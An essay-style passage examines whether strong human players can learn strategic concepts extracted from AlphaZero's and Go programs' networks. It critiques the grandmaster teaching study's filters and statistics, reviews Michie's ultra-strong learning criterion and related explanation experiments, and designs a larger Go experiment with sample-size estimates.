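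Some plans aim to prevent something, such as losing a piece. The preferred line should then show less of the concept than the rejected one, so the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off a move or two later, so that one list of weights had to account for several of AlphaZero's decisions.

Even so, each layer that Schut and colleagues searched has thousands of activations, and comparing a handful of lines yields far fewer conditions, so it is easy to find weights that by chance separate one good plan from its alternatives. They expected many of their candidate concepts to be familiar ideas or to apply to only one position, and they used two filters to remove these.

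### Teaching a weaker network

To test a candidate concept, the researchers collected *prototypes*, which are new positions where the same weights give AlphaZero's preferred line a higher score than a rejected one. They then needed a student that could play chess but did not know the concept, so they used earlier copies of AlphaZero saved during its training. For each concept, they chose the latest copy whose best move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.

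The student trained on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to the finished network's, and was then tested on prototypes it had not seen. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of having a strong teacher. The students that trained on prototypes learned the concept faster than those that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played those positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training.

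The same comparison makes the later results with people harder to interpret. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good chess lessons in general, and a person who improves on a concept's puzzles may have learned other things in addition to the concept, or instead of it.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, a loss that Schut and colleagues attribute to their requirement for the student. A candidate would drop out, for example, if even early copies of the network already found most of its moves. Many of the discarded ideas may have been too easy, so the figure does not show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's ideas cannot be taught.

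### What human games lack

The other filter tested for novelty. Before applying it, the researchers checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games do not. They fed positions from both into the network and compared the *rank* of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If a layer has three activations but the third always equals the sum of the other two, its rank is 2. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the number of positions would not limit the rank.

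| Part of the network | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games varied in 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, or about 5%. At the input, the human games varied in slightly more directions, so the difference at layer 19 isn't simply due to more varied boards. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23, where the gap was largest.

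Rank is only a rough guide to concepts, though. An extra direction might reflect an odd arrangement of pawns that often arises in AlphaZero's games and has no strategic meaning. AlphaZero also trained on its own games, so its network may distinguish more finely between the kinds of positions in those games than between the kinds in human games.

The researchers then tested how well they could rebuild each concept's list of weights from the main directions in each set of games. Suppose a concept has just two weights, 3 and 4. If the human games vary mainly along the first activation, the 3 can be rebuilt from them but the 4 can't, which leaves a squared error of 4² = 16. If AlphaZero's games vary mainly along the second activation, only the 4 can be rebuilt, and the error is 3² = 9. The concept passes because the error is smaller for AlphaZero's games. In the real test, the error had to be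 smaller for AlphaZero's games however many directions the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

A concept can pass the test by a small margin and still be mostly human. The test may also be lenient, because the researchers had found the concepts in positions from AlphaZero's games.

Novelty here also depends on what people have played, not on what they could understand. If grandmasters had never seen a plan, it would be missing from their games whether or not they could learn it. Until someone tries to teach a concept that passes the filter, its absence from human games is equally consistent with players never having seen it and with their being unable to grasp it.

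### Three rounds of puzzles

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. All four hold or have held world championship titles. Kramnik had already compared versions of AlphaZero for McGrath and colleagues, so he, at least, knew its play well.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they chose a move in every position and described their thinking. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation in words. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which puzzles shared a concept. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, of which 24 to 32 were different.

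An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results, which do not identify the players, are:

| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The later paper gives 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the older figure. The one-puzzle difference has little effect on the overall result.

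The players solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, so they could find some of AlphaZero's moves without help. But a player can find the right move for a different reason than AlphaZero's, so a correct answer does not prove that the player knew the concept beforehand or understood AlphaZero's plan after teaching.

### A concept that one player seemed to learn

One player solved none of the four puzzles on one concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues illustrate this concept with two positions in which White plays a quiet move that improves the placement of a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice much later.

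In one position, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5. If Black drives it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. White then has the position the player wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

That pawn matters four moves later, when Black can attack White's queen with a bishop while moving a knight to a square where a white pawn can take it. White takes the knight, lets Black capture the queen, and then captures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for two pieces together worth six. White still has the better position if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is losing if the pawn is still on h7.

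In the other position, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2, preparing to push its b-pawn two squares. That pawn shelters White's king on b1, and chess players learn to keep such pawns at home. In AlphaZero's line, White gives up the pawn, and later a knight, to open the position while Black's pieces are badly placed. The player called the queen move "useful" but the later pawn advance "not natural".

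Provoking a pawn move, sacrificing a queen and opening lines are all familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues also compared the concept with human concepts inside the network and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They think the combination is new, but admit that exactly what the two positions have in common may not be clear. This makes it hard to call the result a strategic concept that a person has grasped. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing people's understanding of a superhuman chess concept by asking them to predict whether it is present in new positions, whereas the grandmasters only had to choose moves.

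The Lichess article questions whether the players lacked a concept at all. It argues that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss an important move further on. The first example fits this well. Any grandmaster knows that a bishop can provoke a pawn move, but to see why it is worth doing here, the player has to foresee a queen sacrifice and judge the resulting position. If that is the difficulty, AlphaZero found the move because it calculates better.

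However, the players can hardly have improved by calculating better, since nobody gets much better at calculating from a dozen worked examples. They may have learned which moves are worth calculating, which would be useful strategic knowledge if the examples taught them to recognise particular situations and not just to expect strange answers.

### How strong the evidence is

If teaching had no effect and the answers were independent, a difference as large as that between 13 of 52 and 24 of 51 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Much of this difference came from the first player, who accounted for five of the eleven extra solutions and whose score could not have fallen because it started at zero. The other three players went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

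The answers were probably not independent either. Each concept was taught to only one player, so if a concept's final four puzzles happened to suit that player, several answers would improve together. Treating each player as a single result avoids this problem but leaves only four results. If each player was as likely to do worse as to do better, all four would improve one time in 16.

Schut and colleagues calculate an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to luck, of 0.12. An average seven standard errors above zero would be very strong evidence of a real gain. But they also report that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with the changes adding up to 11 puzzles. The standard error across the 13 concepts would be smallest if five concepts gained two puzzles each, three gained one, three gained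 none and two lost one, and it would still be about 0.32. The average is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which fits the 2% figure better.

The study had no comparison group, so no statistical test can show what caused the improvement. The test puzzles were new to the players. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents a deliberate or systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder by chance. The players had also had more practice by the end.

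A more serious possibility, which the researchers raise, is that AlphaZero's solutions led the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves of any kind. They reply that top players routinely search for such moves, so they should be less affected than weaker players. That is reasonable, but these players had missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase, so they had room to search differently. After seeing a queen sacrifice and a pawn push in front of the king, a player might give strange moves more attention without having learned when they work. Every puzzle in the final phase came from one of the taught concepts, so the puzzles didn't test whether players would apply an idea in a position where it was wrong.

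The researchers tested their networks more carefully, by comparing them with student networks trained on random positions. A group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have provided the same check on the grandmasters' results. This check is especially important because training on the prototypes improved the networks' chess in general.

The experiment also cannot show how much an explanation would have helped the players learn. Schut and colleagues left explanations out because machine-written explanations may be wrong. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a design that compares people who study only examples with people who also receive a machine's explanation. As Dharna and colleagues note, models can now explain their reasoning in English, so a repeat of the grandmaster study could use explanations as well as examples.

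### The concepts with no improvement

The players did not improve on five of the 13 concepts. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues say that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for humans. But each concept had so few puzzles that an unchanged score is poor evidence that the concept is intrinsically hard.

Suppose teaching worked equally well for every concept and raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With four puzzles before and four after, the player would still show no gain about 34% of the time, just by chance. That would be four or five of the 13 concepts, which is about what happened.

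Each individual success is just as uncertain. If the players had learned nothing and had the same 36% chance of solving every puzzle, their average over both phases, about 13% of concepts would still show a gain of two or more puzzles. One or two of the 13 concepts would then look as successful as the one with the bishop and the queen sacrifice. The overall rise is therefore much better evidence that the players learned something than the result for any single concept.

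The fourth player solved only one more puzzle after teaching than before, across four concepts. This player had the highest score before teaching and may have already known more of the ideas. The examples may also have been hard to connect, since nothing showed which ones belonged together. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as another possible cause. A player who has just studied several deep sacrifices might pass over a simple answer while looking for another sacrifice.

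The players also had a fixed amount of time, and the researchers suspect that unlimited time could have given them a deeper understanding. The researchers would also have liked to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. With only a printed line to study, a player who preferred a different move might never find out what was wrong with that move. Go professionals who had only AlphaGo's published games faced a similar limit, since they could not ask about the moves it did not play.

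### Which concepts reached the players

Even if the players learned all 13 concepts, we would learn little about the concepts they were never shown. The method finds only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can express, is biased toward those that need few activations, and then keeps only those that a network can learn from a small number of examples. A concept that depended on many details, or had more exceptions than rules, would be less likely to be selected. Such concepts are also the ones people would be most likely to find impossible to use in their heads, or perhaps to understand at all.

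The teaching test does not guarantee that people can learn the concepts that pass it. The student was an earlier copy of the same network, with the same internal layout, and could study its examples 50 times while making tiny adjustments to millions of numbers. It might easily pick up a pattern that means nothing to a person. The grandmasters' improvement was therefore not guaranteed, and it is evidence against the view that people cannot learn any of what AlphaZero knows and human games lack. However, it cannot be used to estimate how much of that knowledge they can learn.

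The choice of players also limits how far the result generalizes. Schut and colleagues wanted experts at the edge of human knowledge because they expected the concepts to lie in the *zone of proximal development*, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not alone. Ordinary players might need a different kind of teaching or be unable to learn these concepts. All the positions also came from standard chess, as Lomasov and colleagues point out, so the players could rely on their long experience of similar boards.

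The results suggest that players can learn some AlphaZero concepts from examples. The study did not include players who had more time but no help from AlphaZero, so it doesn't show whether players could have found these concepts alone.

### Familiar ideas in unfamiliar places

Schut and colleagues suggest that the players missed AlphaZero's moves because AlphaZero and humans differ mainly in their *priors*, their expectations about which ideas are likely to matter in a position. On this view, a grandmaster knows every element of the plan but does not think of combining them in that position.

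Schut and colleagues give an example in which White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and begins to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Any grandmaster can move pieces from one wing to the other, but it is difficult to consider doing so in the middle of an attack. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero switches between the two sides of the board more readily than people do and gives less weight to the value of the pieces.

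They add that people and AlphaZero may choose moves by different criteria. AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible against an opponent as strong as itself. A human player may prefer a plan that is difficult for a tired opponent with little time left. Some human habits that AlphaZero evaluates as errors could therefore be sensible in a tournament.

On this account, the players lack very little, which fits the exposure explanation. People get most of their expectations about chess from teachers, books and other people's games, and could presumably get different ones from AlphaZero. Go players did something similar when they stopped assuming that an early 3-3 invasion was bad.

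But players also need priors because they can calculate so little. Suppose a player could give up the queen for two lesser pieces in 1,000 positions, and doing so would be right in five of them. Checking each position for five minutes would take about 83 hours, so it makes sense to rule out the sacrifice almost automatically, even though the player will miss all five. AlphaZero's network also has priors, but its search can check many more moves.

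A player could do better with a sign that narrowed the 1,000 positions to 20, including the five good ones. Checking those 20 would take 100 minutes. Such a sign would be a strategic concept in the full sense, and the pawn on h6 may be part of one. If AlphaZero's predictions depend on signs that a person can remember, a few more examples might be enough to teach them. If they depend on the exact placement of most of the pieces, players would be like the chess master who studied the queen's long win against two bishops and recognised every manoeuvre but still didn't know which one came next.

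## What a decisive test would need

Four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. But no other players studied different positions for comparison, and the concepts had already been screened for being easy to teach. A more decisive experiment would need to test cases where the rival explanations predict different results.

### What each view predicts

Suppose researchers teach players a concept that a Go program uses but people don't yet have. They track the players' progress and give them *transfer tests*, new positions that require the concept, so that players can't pass just by remembering the examples.

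| View | Learning curve | Transfer to new positions | Age of first exposure | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure explanation | Scores rise after teaching and keep rising with practice | Good, even in complicated positions | Players raised on AI start ahead, but others can catch up | Programs speed up learning, and players can later do without them |
| Bar on discovery | The same rise after teaching, but no progress before it | Good for the taught concept, but no help in finding the next one | Players raised on AI use taught concepts well but find no new ones alone | Players need programs to find a concept but not to use it |
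| Bar on unaided use | Scores rise, then level off below what players achieve with a computer | Good in simple positions, worse as players have more to weigh | Players who started as children reach the same ceiling | A large gain, which disappears without the tool |
| Bar on grasping | Players improve only on the examples they studied | None | No difference | Players can repeat the program's verdicts but not predict them |

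To separate the exposure explanation from a bar on discovery, researchers would need strong players who have never learned from a program, and hardly any remain. They could instead invent a variant of Go, perhaps on a board of a different shape, and train a program to play it. Groups of strong players would then spend a year on the variant without seeing the program's games. If they discovered most of the program's ideas on their own, that would be strong evidence against a bar on discovery.

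The test should also account for the age at which players started learning from AI. A child who was seven when Leela Zero came out in October 2017 is now about sixteen, so players raised on AI are only beginning to reach professional strength. Researchers would have to compare them with older players of similar strength who have practised for as many hours. If only the early starters could learn a concept, it would still be within human reach, but adults would face an obstacle, much as people who learn a language late tend to keep an accent.

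### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie, who also proposed the human window, set three standards for machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates them. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the same data.

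AlphaGo Zero is a weak learner by this standard, however well it plays, because it stores its knowledge in millions of weights. The ultra-strong criterion tests whether people can use what they were taught, not whether an explanation seems clear. This makes explanation an empirical question, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. The criterion also requires a comparison group, which neither Roycroft's endgame experiment nor the grandmaster study had.

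Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment that met the criterion. They gave 43 cognitive science students an invented chemistry problem, with 21 observations of which substances turn into which through two kinds of reaction. They also told the students whether each of ten pairs of substances was "exothermic". From the same data, a program called Metagol learned that a pair is exothermic if two reactions, of either kind, lead from one substance to the other.

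Of the 22 students who looked for the rule themselves, only one found it. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After they saw Metagol's rule, their average rose to 5.24. Practice might explain part of that rise, but another 21 students, who saw the rule without first looking for it, averaged 4.33. Under Michie's criterion, the relevant comparison is between 4.33 and 1.76. The difference is 3.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

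The problem was a disguised family tree. The two reactions stood for "father" and "mother", and an exothermic pair was a grandparent and a grandchild. The students had known the concept of a grandparent since childhood, but nearly all of them failed to find it in this unfamiliar setting during a session of about 20 minutes. In Go, the same result would look like evidence that humans cannot discover the concept.

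### When explanations do harm

A machine's explanation can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. A learning program found rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. One group of 29 people studied these explanations alongside practice positions, while another 29 practised without them.

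The explanations helped in positions that a player can win in two moves. The rule there is to make two threats at once, because the opponent can block only one, while leaving the opponent no threats. In positions that need three moves, the explanations lowered the scores of the people who had studied them. The rule for these positions is longer. The player has to make a single threat, let the opponent block it, and make sure that the resulting position can be won in two moves.

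Ai and colleagues explain the results by a *cognitive window*, the idea that an explanation helps only if the rule is short enough to learn and easier to apply than working out the answer directly. They estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that members of the public could manage rules with two clauses and students could manage four. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses. But the estimates come from the same experiment, so its results don't independently test them. The samples were also small, and one comparison was between groups of two and seven students.

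Children work out the strategy of noughts and crosses by playing, so it is clearly within human understanding. People scored low on three-move wins because the explanation they were given was harder to follow than the game, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that they had reached the limit of what people can understand.

The order of lessons also matters. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight using a balance. Those who learned to merge two sorted rows into one before learning to sort became better at sorting than those who learned the skills in the opposite order. A Go player might similarly fail to learn a program's concept because nobody had taught the simpler ideas it depends on. Michie and Hayes-Michie remarked earlier that experts teach apprentices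 mostly through a carefully graded series of examples.

Explanations by language models have not solved these problems. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper, describes a trial in which 144 people learned to find a faulty part in a circuit. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the number of parts that could be faulty. One group studied only examples, another also read explanations by language models, and a third read short explanations by an expert. Overall, the three groups did about equally well.

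Among the 56 people who performed best at the start, the expert's explanations improved performance on circuits, but the models' longer explanations did not, even though a panel of language models had rated them highly. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs another test. Newer models may also teach better than the ones used, which dated from early 2025 and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. A new test should measure how learners perform rather than rely on another model's rating of the explanations.

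### A Go experiment

To test whether people can learn a Go program's concepts, researchers could draw 24 at random from a strong network. They should keep the concepts that a weaker network fails to learn from examples, because people may have trouble with the same ones. They would also have to check that each concept affects how the network plays. Schut and colleagues did this for familiar chess themes. They pushed AlphaZero's activations slightly towards a concept, and the program then solved more puzzles on that theme.

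The lessons should also cover a few ideas that are new to the participants but that good teachers already know how to explain. If they failed to learn these, the researchers would know the lessons were flawed.

Researchers would then randomly assign players to four groups with equal study time. The first group would study positions that share a concept, together with the program's preferred continuations. The second would study the same number of positions from the program's games, chosen without regard to any concept, like the comparison networks in the grandmaster study. The third would see the concept positions with a short explanation written by an experienced teacher. The fourth could try their own moves in the concept positions and see how the program replied.

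*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) offers a model for testing the explanations. Participants solve chess puzzles with no advice, advice written by a person, or advice written by a language model, and the researchers rotate these conditions evenly across sets of puzzles. But the advice stays on the screen while people play, so the study tests whether they can follow written instructions. To test whether players can use a concept unaided, researchers would have to remove the advice first.

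Giving the concept a name might help players remember it, but asking them to invent one is unlikely to be enough. In a separate experiment with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues found that those who could name a rule scored higher on questions about it. But asking students to think of a name before they answered did not generally improve their scores.

All four groups would take the same tests on new positions, without a computer and with perhaps two minutes for each move. Given an hour, a strong player might find the right move by reading out variations without using the concept. The players would then solve a different set of positions with unlimited time and a program. The program would show how strongly the concept was present and let players explore moves, but it would not recommend or evaluate any, so that players couldn't copy its answer.

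In half of the test positions, the taught plan should look suitable but be a mistake. Players who had learned only to expect strange moves would do badly on these. In the other half, missing the plan should lose at least two points, so that knowing it makes a clear difference.

Researchers should score each move by the points it loses rather than by whether it matches the program's choice. A different move that loses a tenth of a point is almost perfect, but strict matching would count it as wrong. It would also give no credit to a player who understood the idea but chose another good way to carry it out. In the grandmaster study, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one. A program other than the teacher should grade the moves, after a long search, so that players don't get credit for learning the teacher's mistakes.

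The players would take further tests after three months and after a year. Some would continue to practise in between and others would not, which would show how much people forget and whether more practice still helps. Each group should include players who learned Go with AI as well as professionals who learned it before 2016.

### How many players

The number of players depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Suppose they count a move as correct if it loses less than half a point. In the 2023 version of the grandmaster study, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 46%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large between two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need

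*n* = 2.8² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 0.21² ≈ 78 answers in each group,

or about 80. But players who study random strong positions will probably improve too. If they reached 36%, about half of the original gain, only ten percentage points would separate them from the players who studied the concept. The researchers would then need

*n* = 2.8² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 375 answers in each group,

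and should plan for about 380.

These figures assume that every answer is independent, but a strong player tends to do well on many positions. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of answers by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of answers from each player and *r* is the correlation between two answers by the same player. With 12 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Each group then needs 380 × 2.1 = 798 answers, which takes 67 players. Four such groups would need 268 players, more than a fifth of the 1,241 professionals whose games Choi and colleagues studied. The experiment would probably have to include strong amateurs.

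Asking each player more questions helps only up to a point. With the same correlation, the test would still need at least 38 players in each group even if each answered thousands of questions.

If each of the 67 players in a group learned three of the 24 concepts, about eight players would learn each concept. With four test positions per concept, the group would give only about 34 answers on each. Those answers could contribute to an overall average, but they would be too few to show that people cannot learn a particular concept. The researchers would have to retest the concepts with the lowest scores, using new players and new positions, since some of those scores would be low by chance.

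### How to interpret a failure

Even an experiment of this size could miss an improvement of a few percentage points. With 380 independent answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about seven percentage points.

If scores clearly failed to improve, the teaching might still be the cause. The Island Game shows that a bad explanation can lower scores on something people can easily learn. Failure would be more informative if players had learned familiar ideas from the same kind of lessons, and if several good teachers had tried different approaches to the new ideas.

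The players might also need more time. Suppose every doubling of practice adds three percentage points to a player's score. Going from 100 to 200 hours adds three points, but the next three points take another 200 hours, and the three after that take 400. Researchers who stopped at 200 hours could easily mistake this slow progress for a ceiling.

There may also be no compact concept to teach, as is perhaps true of the chess endings that experts could not divide into meaningful stages. Players might still be unable to match the program in such positions without its help, even though there is no single idea that they failed to understand.

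The case for a structural barrier would be stronger if players all levelled off at about the same score, regardless of how they were taught or the age at which they started. It would be even stronger if a network with human-like limits did learn the concept from the same lessons as the players. To build such a network, researchers could begin with one that imitates professional moves, let it examine only a few dozen positions before each move, and restrict how much information it can carry from one step to the next.

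If this network could apply the concept in new positions, the lessons must have contained enough information, and the concept must have a fairly compact form. The players' failure would then need another explanation. The network's success would also suggest that working memory was not the obstacle, since the network had similar limits. The obstacle might instead be the kinds of ideas that human minds form.

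If the network failed until researchers relaxed its memory limit, that would point to working memory as the cause and support the view that people can't use the strategies unaided. Either conclusion depends on how well the network's limits match a person's, and there is no agreed way to match them. For example, limiting a network to four numbers is not the same as limiting a person to four chunks, because one number can carry a great deal of information.

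Predictions made in advance would provide better evidence. Researchers could estimate how many features a player must weigh to use each concept, and predict which concepts people would fail to use unaided. If the predictions came true, and players with better working memories could use more of the difficult concepts, poor teaching would be unlikely to explain the failures.

### Whether failures could ever prove a bar on grasping

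A claim that nobody could understand a concept implies that no aid would help, including aids not yet invented, as Boudry and colleagues point out. A failed lesson therefore rules out only the method used. The claim would be false if one player learned the concept, even after ten years.

One way around this would be to prove that the concept has no description short enough for a person to learn. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a result is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and Ai and colleagues base their measure of mental effort on a variant of this idea. But mathematicians have proved that no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so failing to find a short description doesn't show that none exists. Ai and colleagues say it is still an open question how to examine "non-explainability".

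A defender of the bar can reply that this standard of proof is too high. Nobody has tried every way of teaching chess to dogs, but people are right to believe that dogs will never learn it. And if supporters of the exposure explanation blame the teacher for every failure, no result could count against their view either. They should say beforehand how much teaching would be enough, perhaps five years with the best methods available, and accept a failure after that as evidence against it.

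This demand is fair, but failed lessons are only part of the evidence that dogs cannot understand chess. People learn chess, so the game can be taught, and dogs show no sign of understanding even its simplest rules. For Go, the defender would need evidence that some other learner can acquire the concept from the same lessons and that people make no progress towards it. The players would also have to fail with every available tool and unlimited time.
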